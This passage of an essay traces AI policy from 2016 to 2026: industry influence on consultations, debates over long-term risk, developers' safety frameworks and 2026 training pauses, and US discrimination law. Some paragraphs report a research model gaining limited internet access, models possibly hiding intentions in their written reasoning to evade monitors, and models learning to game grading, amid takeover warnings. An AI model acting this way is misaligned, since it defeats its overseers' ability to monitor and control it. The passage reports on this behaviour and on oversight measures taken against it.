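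In other cases officials had made up their minds beforehand. The aviation regulator announced its rule for small drones in June 2016, days before OSTP published its questions, so the government was already adapting existing rules to one new technology at a time. People also moved between industry and government. Megan Smith, the chief technology officer who co-signed NSTC's covering letter, was a former Google vice-president. Someone with that background might agree with Google without reading its submission.

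A match between a submission and a government report is weaker evidence of influence if officials were likely to reach the same idea by themselves. If, hypothetically, there is an even chance that a submission influenced a report, and an influenced report would include the submission's proposal 90% of the time, the strength of the evidence depends on how often officials would have included the proposal anyway. If they would have done so in 60% of cases, finding it in the report raises the chance of influence only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. If they would have done so in only 5% of cases, the chance rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%. Advice to rely on existing regulators is weak evidence because officials could easily have thought of it themselves. They were less likely to think of a "Warnock-Style" commission, so that match is stronger evidence, although less so because Nesta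 made a similar proposal.

Better evidence of a company's influence would be a draft dated before the consultation and a final text with changes that only that company had requested. Minutes of meetings or internal emails would also help. There is not much of this evidence for 2016 to 2020. OSTP and both parliamentary committees asked questions without publishing a draft. The budget office published draft guidance for comment in January 2020, but its ten principles had the same headings in the final version. Visitor records from the Obama White House show that Google's staff went there often, but not what they said about AI. None of this ties a change in an official text to a particular company's submission.

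### Did "AI ethics" displace regulation?

Some scholars think companies had most of their influence before officials wrote anything, by shaping which remedies seemed reasonable. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argued in *The Intercept* in 2019 that technology companies had promoted and funded "ethical AI" to avoid enforceable restrictions. Ochigame described three options for governments: leave the matter to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that did little harm to profits, or restrict and ban some uses. In Ochigame's account, companies backed the first two to keep the third off the agenda. Ben Wagner had warned in "Ethics as an Escape from Regulation" (2018) that ethics was becoming the easy alternative to law.

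The submissions fit this account fairly well. Google recommended self-regulatory bodies, IBM recommended best practices, and the peers, who had asked whether to regulate AI, proposed a voluntary code. But it is much harder to show that ethics displaced regulation, because that depends on what governments would have done otherwise. Congress was failing to pass a general privacy law long before anyone funded AI ethics. In the European Union, ethical guidelines came first and a law followed.

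In "From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing" (2020), Elettra Bietti replied that critics were too quick to treat moral philosophy as a corporate tool. Bietti accepted that companies misuse ethical language, but argued that people still need moral reasoning to say what is wrong with a technology or a company's ethics programme.

Company funding does not always lead to conclusions that suit the company either. Timnit Gebru was at Microsoft when she and Joy Buolamwini published a study in 2018 showing that commercial face-analysis software, including Microsoft's, made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Campaigners used it to argue for bans on police face recognition. The study is good evidence against the claim that companies control what ethicists find, but weaker evidence against the suspicion that funding affects which questions most researchers choose to study.

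### Whether governments respond to comments

Newer consultations give some idea of how a government could show its reasoning. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three from 2023 and 2024. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI, the United States 326 on AI models that anyone can download, and Colombia 73 on a plan for ethical AI. Far less than 1% of each country's population took part.

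Colombia's draft and final version allow a before-and-after comparison, which is missing for 2016. Colombia released the draft shortly before the consultation and published the final version six days after comments closed. Officials told Aaronson and Moreno that they had analysed the comments carefully and included relevant contributions, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. The American report acknowledged the comments but did not show what difference they made. Australia linked public concerns to planned measures, such as a temporary expert group to design safeguards, and responded to suggestions from named organisations and an anonymous individual.

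Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments was "responsive", because none had really changed its policy. That seems harsh on Australia, which set up the expert group. They also relied mainly on what governments published, so they could have missed a comment that changed an official's mind if no published document recorded it. The Commons committee of 2016 showed where its ideas came from about as well as Australia did, since its footnotes cite numbered submissions, but it had no power to act on them.

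## Whether long-term risk was too speculative for policy

The White House's 2016 report gave fears of superintelligence little weight but still recommended some research on long-term problems. Two Washington think tanks had told OSTP that talk of machines escaping human control was itself a problem, and that officials should avoid it or argue against it.

### The sceptics' case

Ryan Hagemann wrote response 111, *A Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), for the Niskanen Center, a libertarian group. He said that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

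Hagemann borrowed the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. People can estimate the probability of a risk, as insurers do for house fires, but not of an uncertainty. Hagemann considered runaway AI an uncertainty, if it was possible at all, and thought it irrational to weigh such a scenario against benefits people already enjoyed. In Hagemann's view, regulators should act only "when and if the prospect of harm becomes realistic enough".

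Three claims support this advice, and any of them could be true without the others. Hagemann expected general AI to be a long way off. He thought alarm could "impede development in this nascent field" by prompting reckless rules. He also wanted officials to focus on "actual or predictable risks of existing or emerging technology".

Hagemann had written that nobody knew whether a runaway AI was possible. Daniel Castro and Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, which promotes the use of data, were more certain. They asked OSTP to help dispel "alarmist myths", including the idea that AI might "eradicate the human race". They argued at some length about jobs and biased algorithms, but gave no argument for dismissing the fear of extinction.

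Neither group returned to the subject when the government asked for comments again in 2018. Castro's second response, in NITRD's *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018), doesn't mention general AI or extinction. This section therefore relies on the 2016 texts for the sceptical case.

### "Many decades out"

Hagemann's description of AI in 2016 was accurate. The systems were narrow, and most specialists agreed that general AI was distant. ACM SIGAI, the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, told OSTP that superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive.

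People on the other side also thought general AI could be far off. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price cited a survey in which most AI researchers thought it more likely than not within the century, and accepted that it might be "decades away". But he thought it would be a mistake to leave the issue to another generation because it sounded like science fiction or because other issues seemed more pressing. So in 2016 the two camps mostly disagreed about what to do in the few decades they might have before general AI arrived.

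Hagemann wrote that true general AI was unlikely in the near term. He gave no date, but if he meant about five years, he was right. He also wrote that the most serious concerns about how autonomous systems make value-based choices were "likely many decades out", and that was wrong. Amodei recalls in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that only four years earlier models could hardly write a line of coherent code, whereas they now write most of the software at the leading developers. People still argue over whether such models count as general AI, but the models are not narrow tools, and companies now spend a lot of effort checking how they behave when they act on their own.

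Opinion at the top of the industry had changed by 30 May 2023. That day the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, whose ideas on fail-safe design had gone into the company's response to OSTP. The chief executives of Google, Microsoft, Meta and IBM did not sign, nor did Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who thought the fear absurd.

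In 2016, ACM SIGAI complained that the media listened to "celebrity non-experts". That objection no longer held by 2023, when the people signing the warning included the heads of three leading developers, though their signatures can't show that the danger is real.

Governments followed within months. On 1 and 2 November 2023 the UK held a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. It said that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A little over seven years earlier, Hagemann had asked officials to avoid that sort of language.

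### Thresholds, pauses and a review

Hagemann never said what would make a harm "realistic enough". The developers later gave some answers in documents usually called safety frameworks. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

A framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes levels of each that the company tests its models against. In OpenAI's version, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. At "Critical" it also needs them during development, because a company could do harm with a model it never sells. In its first version, Anthropic promised to pause training if safeguards fell behind. Since then, the law has begun to require some of this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "catastrophic" risks as California defines them and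 "systemic" risks under EU law.

In 2026 developers began to pause some of their work. OpenAI slowed its scaling and paused some reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, cites both a security incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

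OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause soon after, in which the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training.

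Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the first pause. Automated tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff must then stop the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This may be hard to judge, because research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what it is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. Nick Bostrom had listed interrupting systems without resistance as a research topic in 2016, and it had now become a practical need.

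Anthropic gave a different reason for its delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main paragraph of an essay that Amodei published on 30 November. Anthropic had planned to begin the main training of its next model in November but postponed it at least six weeks, to January. It wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety-related work.

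None of this shows that a catastrophe is coming. The best outside evidence for how close one might be is *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low, and METR's best guess was that this was correct.

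METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. The sceptics can fairly point out that an independent evaluator found little danger in 2026, but the main protection METR identified, the models' limited capability, weakens as models improve.

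Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, was much more worried. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto in November of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The concern was that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Christiano and Amodei both helped write, had illustrated this problem with a cleaning robot that switches off its cameras.

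Christiano's warning has a date, which makes it more useful than most forecasts about AI. If nothing of the kind has happened by the end of 2029, people should trust such warnings less, though the warning calls the risk "high" without giving a probability, and a high risk doesn't guarantee the event.

The absence of an AI catastrophe since 2016 is weak evidence against long-term risk. Someone who put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year would have expected about a 90% chance of ten years without one. Groups concerned about long-term risk mostly expected the danger to come with far more capable systems, so a safe decade is also close to what they predicted.

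### Whether the talk did damage

Investment in AI grew despite alarm about its risks, even in 2023, when any deterrent effect should have been clearest. The Internet Association, a trade body, had told OSTP that private investment in AI reached $14.9 billion in 2014. By 2024, private investment in the United States alone was about $109 billion, according to Stanford's AI Index. The two figures probably don't cover exactly the same things, but no difference in counting would turn this increase into a decline. Investment might have grown even faster without the warnings, though nobody has shown that it would have.

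Talk of extinction may have sped up AI development. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI and probably the best-known person warning of AI disaster, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Hagemann had cited OpenAI as proof that the private sector was ahead of government on long-term risk, quoting its promise to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI added a profit-making arm in 2019 and restructured it as a more conventional company in 2025, with the non-profit foundation holding about a quarter of the shares.

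Hagemann's other fear, that alarm would lead to reckless regulation, has held up better. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) called 2023 and early 2024 "banner years" for panic about AI. Adam Thierer had argued for patience eight years earlier in the Mercatus Center's response to OSTP. Some campaigners did ask for drastic measures in those years, including a halt to the largest training runs. But the most abrupt action a Western regulator took against a chatbot in 2023 was over privacy, not long-term risk, when Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks.

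The damage that Hagemann predicted is therefore hard to find, at least up to 2026. A burdensome law passed because of exaggerated fear would be better evidence of it, but American laws on frontier models have so far mostly required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

### Present harms, and who gains from the warnings

People who have little else in common with the Niskanen Center also want attention on present harms. In 2017 Privacy International complained that speculation distracted regulators from systems already in use. It wanted stricter rules on those systems, while the think tanks mostly wanted lighter ones. Hagemann's 2016 response discusses lost jobs and recommends retraining and unemployment insurance, but doesn't mention biased decisions. Castro and New did discuss bias. They opposed making companies disclose their algorithms and favoured "responsibility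 by design", under which developers look for discriminatory effects before release. Two years later Castro criticised this approach because it put the burden on developers rather than on the operators who decide how to use a system.

In *Request for Information Response*, Hagemann (2018) also wanted operators to be accountable for the results. The government would correct "known, quantifiable, and clearly-identifiable harms" after they occurred. This could work for a refused loan if the applicant finds out and the lender can reverse the decision, but it can't work for the irreversible harms that worried the long-term groups.

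The strongest modern version of the complaint is that talk of extinction uses up attention. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared texts by MIRI, the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster progress and little regulation. They argue that stories about existential risk shift governance towards speculative dangers. They also criticize the other camps, and accuse some critics of present harms of treating reform as hopeless.

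The study covers one text from each group, so it is better evidence of how the stories differ than of how they affected policy. It also notes that the EU's AI Act, probably the most important AI law of the period, concentrates on present harms.

Extinction hardly featured in American policy before 2023, yet Congress passed no general law on privacy or algorithmic discrimination in those years, which suggests that something other than concern about extinction prevented one. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether such concern distracts the public from present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK, they showed participants headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people worry more about catastrophe but did not make them worry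 less about bias or misinformation.

The critics have better evidence, though, that long-term risk crowds out present harms among officials, whose time is more limited than the public's capacity for concern. More than 100 campaigners, unions and experts wrote to the British prime minister before the Bletchley summit to complain that it had marginalised the people AI affected most. Fears about frontier AI led the UK to found its AI Safety Institute in the month of the summit. When ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on freedom of speech or on bias, which is one of the main present harms.

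Some critics also suspect that the warnings help the companies that give them. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said in October 2023 that large companies were stoking fear of extinction to win rules that would hurt open-source competitors. Altman had asked the US Senate that May for an agency to license powerful models, and a licence is easier for a rich company to get. Amodei's essays have drawn the same suspicion. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha calls it "a familiar critique" and rejects it, but on little more than an impression that Amodei is sincere.

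The 2026 delay is a better test of sincerity than anyone's impression, because it required a sacrifice. Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay uses up much of a lead. However, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A company can also believe its own warning and profit from it, in which case its motives are not evidence of whether the warning is true.

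The sceptics were right that present harms deserved attention in 2016, as the Dutch benefit scandal shows, but they were wrong to treat this as a reason to ignore long-term risk. Funding the Future of Life Institute's request, about $55 million a year, would not have prevented audits of the risk scores used in courts.

### The advice to wait

Waiting is sensible if a warning comes before the harm, somebody is watching for it, and there is then time to act. Hagemann covered the second condition by telling regulators to keep watch. Having enough time to act has turned out to be the hardest condition to meet. The first American state law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, a little over three years after the November 2022 release of ChatGPT, which gave most people their first sight of the new models. All the progress in AI coding that Amodei describes took only four years.

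In his 2018 response, Hagemann complained that driverless cars had "caught flat-footed" the regulators, and that earlier thought would have spared everyone trouble. He asked officials to act before AI spread by removing rules that might hold it back, but to leave harms until they were known. He gave no reason why officials could foresee which rules would get in the way but not which harms would occur.

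An official can work backwards from the cost of a precaution to decide whether it is worthwhile, which weakens the objection that nobody could put a number on the danger. If a precaution costs c and would remove a share r of the chance of a disaster costing L, it pays for itself when the chance of the disaster is above c/(rL). Suppose, for illustration, that the disaster would cost $10 trillion and that ten years of safety research at $55 million a year would remove one hundredth of its probability. The break-even chance is then $550 million divided by $100 billion, or 0.55%, so the official only needs to judge whether the chance of the disaster is above about 1 in 180.

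Hagemann could reply that both the $10 trillion and the one hundredth are made up, and that a big enough imaginary loss will justify anything. That is a fair worry, which is why the cost matters so much. A regulation that cost the economy $100 billion and was no more effective would break even only if the disaster were certain. On the same assumptions, the arithmetic justifies cheap research but not expensive rules.

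Advice to delay regulation was reasonable in 2016, and MIRI gave it too. By 2025, according to Oldenburg and Papyshev, MIRI wanted an international effort to halt AI development or strictly regulate it. But it was a mistake to delay preparation, which was inexpensive and took years.

### What preparation in 2016 could have achieved

A law on advanced AI written in 2016 would probably have targeted the wrong systems, because legislators would have had AlphaGo and driverless cars in mind. Researchers at Google didn't publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, until June 2017.

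More research would have had mixed results. MIRI wanted a good deal of pure mathematics, and in 2020 it announced that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Other early work succeeded. In June 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to what they wanted. The software learned to predict these preferences and used the prediction as its goal. After about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour of a person's time, the robot could do a backflip, which is very hard to specify by hand.

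Developers later used the same method to make language models follow instructions, which was progress on one of the problems that Bostrom had called "shovel ready". It also made chatbots good enough to sell, which helped start the race that now worries the method's inventors. Extra public money might have made both the safety progress and the race happen sooner.

Institutions look like the better choice. Price asked OSTP for a standing body to monitor AI, consult and coordinate. He wanted its remit to include long-term issues explicitly from the start, so that they would not always be neglected in favour of short-term ones. The White House council told officials to watch for milestones, but a new administration took over three months later, and its 2020 guidance excluded general AI as speculative. Britain did not set up a body roughly like the one Price described until 2023. With seven more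 years, such a body could have trained staff and worked out how to test models for dangerous behaviour. METR still found this testing inadequate in 2026.

Only a law could have made a company stop, and Amodei was still asking for one in November 2026. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles Amodei proposed for that law: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to pace the most advanced development.

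## Whether existing law was enough

When Amodei asked for a law in November 2026, he assumed that existing laws could not make a developer slow down. Ten years earlier, trade associations had told OSTP that the United States already had most of the law it needed for AI. They had hiring, lending and driverless cars in mind, and their argument has held up much better in those areas than for the models that worried Amodei.

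### The trade associations' case

Emma Peck of Engine, a group representing start-ups, argued that AI was too varied for one set of rules. The term covered everything from content recommendations to the "hypothetical sentient beings" of science fiction, and a rule that suited driverless cars would make little sense in a hospital. Peck also worried about the transport department's hint that it might require approval of driverless technology before it reached the road. Since such software improves with use, Peck wrote, keeping it off the road might also delay safety features.

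Bijan Madhani, responding for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members included Google and Facebook, wrote that AI platforms were "not emerging in a regulatory vacuum", because expert agencies already oversaw fields such as energy, finance and transport. Madhani said the government should bring those agencies together before considering new rules, and should then prefer guidelines and self-regulation. CCIA's response closely resembles Google's, including the requests for robust datasets and friendlier copyright law abroad, so it adds little independent support.

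Peck thought existing law also dealt with privacy, because the danger lay in the data rather than the AI. Rules written for AI, Peck argued, would "only delay the growth of AI technologies with no real public benefit". But Privacy International was worried about inferences drawn from harmless data, and in those cases the danger comes from the analysis.

James Cooper, the law professor, wanted the government to wait for actual or likely harm before acting, and gave three reasons in the file that OSTP published. First, if harm has occurred, officials at least know there is something to fix. Second, people differ in what they want and in how much precautions burden them, so a single standard fits many of them badly. Third, a policy aimed at harm doesn't need rewriting whenever the technology changes.

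Cooper also expected competition to correct much of the bias, because a lender that wrongly turns away good borrowers leaves a profit for its rivals. Cooper's example was a car dealer serving people with poor credit. After it learned to tell lasting risks from temporary ones, it made more money and offered more credit to the better borrowers.

Governments have no such competitors, so Cooper thought their use of AI "should be the primary focus of policy concern". The Dutch benefit scandal later supported this view.

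John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) made a similar argument in the 2018 responses that NITRD posted. He advised "using caution before adopting new laws, regulations, or taxes" and preferred voluntary standards, with companies vouching for their own compliance. But California had just passed a privacy act, and Miller feared that other states would follow with conflicting versions, so ITI asked for a national privacy law, which Congress still hasn't passed.

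### What disparate-impact law covers

Mark MacCarthy of SIIA, the software industry's association, made the most careful legal argument. He relied on disparate impact, a legal test for rules that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group without sufficient justification. The test does not require proof that the employer or lender meant to discriminate.

In employment, the test comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and applies whether a person, a questionnaire or a neural network rejects the applicant. The applicant must first show that a practice, such as a written exam, disproportionately rejects one group. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to another practice that would meet the employer's needs with less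 harm to the group.

MacCarthy illustrated the test with a 2007 study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, of car insurers that set premiums partly by credit score. An invented example shows what the FTC had to check. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $600 a year in claims for a driver with a low score and $400 for one with a high score, and charges each driver that amount. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B have low scores, group A pays $520 on average and group B pays $460.

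That $60 difference is the disproportionate effect. Next, the score must predict claims and not simply stand in for race. If low scorers cost more than high scorers within both group A and group B, the score contains information that race doesn't. If the difference disappears within each group, the insurer is in effect charging by race. The last step is to look for a model that predicts claims equally well with a smaller gap between the groups.

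By MacCarthy's account, the scores passed because they predicted claims, their predictive power didn't come from a link with race, and the FTC found no equally good alternative. The $60 gap in the invented example would therefore be lawful. One FTC commissioner dissented from the agency's findings because the insurers had supplied the data. MacCarthy acknowledged that many people would still find the gap unfair, and that some states had banned the scores. These differing views reflected an old disagreement about whether discrimination law should stop individuals from being misjudged or improve the position of disadvantaged groups.

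Competition won't close this gap either. An insurer that stopped using an accurate score would have to charge everyone the same, and its safest customers would leave for a cheaper rival. Cooper's argument works for bias that comes from mistakes, because mistakes cost companies money, but insurers save money by using accurate scores like these.

The test also has limited reach. MacCarthy wrote that discrimination law covered only certain industries and contexts, and listed insurance among them. But no federal statute clearly applies disparate impact to car insurance, which states regulate, so the example may describe a test that no federal court would have applied. Home insurance, by contrast, falls under fair-housing law. *Senate Banking Subcommittee Issues Testimony From National Fair Housing Alliance President Rice* lists early settlements with Prudential, State Farm, Nationwide and Allstate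 over scoring, underwriting and pricing.

SIIA wanted further discussion of bias audits. It thought a "universal audit requirement for all statistical models including AI" was too broad, which seems right, since such a requirement would have covered weather forecasts. A requirement limited to important decisions about people is a harder case. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, although a state review in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement.

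A hiring tool can also pass an audit overall while systematically screening out black applicants, according to Stanford research reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). Suppose a tool accepts 20 of 100 black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants at one employer, and the reverse at another. Combined, it accepts 60 of 200 from each group, so an overall audit would show no disparity.

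### Three cases under old law

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, under the Fair Housing Act of 1968 over the software that chooses who sees a housing advertisement. Meta settled and paid $115,054, the most the Act allowed and roughly half a minute of its revenue that year. It also built a system that compares the people who could have seen an advertisement with those who did, and adjusts delivery so that the two groups match more closely.

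The case is relevant to Cooper's theory that women saw fewer advertisements for well-paid jobs because other advertisers outbid the employer. Muhammad Ali and colleagues tested Facebook's ad delivery in "Discrimination through Optimization" (2019). In one experiment, they made the pictures in their advertisements so transparent that software could detect them but people couldn't. Facebook still showed the advertisements to different proportions of men and women depending on the hidden picture. Rival bids can't explain a difference between advertisements that look identical to every user, so Facebook's predictions must have contributed. Cooper may have been partly right about the auction, but Facebook was also at fault, and existing law was enough to make it change.

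The second case concerned Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged in December 2023 that the system had produced thousands of false matches, more often in areas with many black or Asian residents, and that staff had followed, searched and accused innocent customers. The FTC relied on its power over "unfair" business practices, which dates from 1938. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for security and agreed to delete the images and the software built from them. The remedy was severe, even though the law doesn't mention AI. But it came more than three years after the company had stopped using the system, and it brought the customers no compensation.

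Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday is the largest of the three. Workday sells software that employers use to sort job applications, and Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, says employers using it rejected him more than 100 times. The oldest of the laws he sued under dates from 1866 (*Mobley v. Workday*, 2024). The claims that went forward were for disparate impact, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

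Workday mainly objected that it is not the employer. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent" because the employers had plausibly handed it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. SAP's witness had left customers responsible for how they used its systems, but under the agency theory a supplier can be liable as well.

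The court has continued to read old statutes broadly. In March 2026 it held that the 1967 age-discrimination law protects applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reports. In June it let applicants outside California proceed with claims under that state's law, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its headquarters there. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* notes that in July the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately.

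Nobody has yet established whether Workday's software discriminates. Workday denies it and says its technology looks only at qualifications. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group, arguing that there was no evidence its AI had scored them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027, about four years after Mobley sued. Employers have kept using the software, and Sellers cites court filings that put the number of applications rejected through it at about 1.1 billion.

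The case also shows a weakness in Cooper's reliance on competition. Suppose ten employers each have a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting a good candidate. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the candidate is one in 1,024. If they all rely on the same score, the chance is one in two, and no rival is left to hire the person and profit from the others' mistake. Workday, whose software is used by more than 11,500 organisations, replies that its customers configure the tools differently and that two companies built them, so the real situation is somewhere between these extremes.

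### When the government stops enforcing the law

The trade associations assumed that agencies would enforce existing laws. MacCarthy urged the agencies to acquire the technical skills to find discriminatory algorithms. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, did support Mobley in 2024 and cited its own guidance on AI in hiring.

It later deleted that guidance. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil-rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order can't change Title VII, so private lawsuits like Mobley's continue. But a private plaintiff has to suspect discrimination, find a lawyer and obtain the supplier's data, whereas an agency can open an investigation on its own authority.

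The housing department had already tried to narrow the test for algorithms in 2019, when it proposed extra defences for landlords and lenders who relied on a model. *Comments opposing HUD NPRM algorithmic defenses* argues that the proposal would have made it "practically impossible" for victims to get a hearing. A court blocked the final rule in October 2020. MacCarthy's description of the law was mostly accurate in 2016, but neither the law nor the will to enforce it was guaranteed to last.

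### Models that belong to no sector

A hospital that uses a language model to suggest treatments must follow medical rules, and a bank that uses the same model to assess loans must follow banking rules. Neither set of rules governs how the developer trained the model, whether it tested for dangerous abilities, or what its staff do with the model before release. This gap hardly mattered in 2016, because an AI system was usually built for a single task, such as reading eye scans.

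Older laws still cover some of what these models do. Pennsylvania sued a chatbot operator whose bot presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Developers can also face ordinary lawsuits after an accident, and the prospect of paying damages should make them careful.

That incentive fails for the largest harms because a company can't pay more than it has, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in 1986. In a hypothetical case, a $100 million precaution lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The precaution is worth $1 billion to society, but a company with $50 billion to lose saves only $50 million in expected damages, so it has no financial reason to take it. Cooper's rule that harm should come first works best when whoever causes the harm can pay for it.

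Three states have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report what they found about catastrophic risk when they release a model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

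California's legislature found that leading developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The governor's office said the state's law also filled a gap left by Congress. New York Governor Kathy Hochul likewise blamed federal inaction when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. That act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also applies to developers with over $500 million in revenue (The Paypers, "New York RAISE Act", 2026), who must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

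The California law lets a company write its own framework. A company can comply by promising little and doing it, and most of what the state learns comes from the company's own reports. Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (2026) as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, so it is too early to know how much they will find. The law covers only a handful of very rich companies, so it is still far from the universal requirement that SIIA opposed.

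### Britain kept to its regulators

The UK has stayed close to what the American associations recommended. A government White Paper of March 2023 set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the right to challenge decisions. It proposed a central team to support the regulators, but no new regulator and, at first, no new legal duties.

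The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records an early discussion in the Lords. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute thought the approach still made sense for language models, because using one to write poetry carries different risks from using it to recommend medical treatment. Katherine Holden of techUK agreed, but said that some of Britain's more than 95 regulators had not considered what AI meant for them. Ostmann added that some could not write rules or demand much information, and some had to go to court to enforce anything.

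Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, saw a larger gap. Many risks of general-purpose models come from decisions "made upstream by developers", and very few British regulators had the power to examine those decisions. In 2024 a new Labour government promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, which would have filled that gap. The government had not introduced them by 4 June 2026, when the Lords debated whether Britain needed an AI bill covering every sector.

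Lord Holmes of Richmond, who had asked for the debate, complained that employers' software was rejecting young job applicants who didn't know AI was involved. Most speakers wanted legislation, though of different kinds (Hansard, 2026). Lord Harper, a Conservative who opposed a single AI regulator, still favoured a short law requiring existing regulators to apply common principles. Baroness Harding asked for a commission like Warnock's, as the long-term groups had in 2016.

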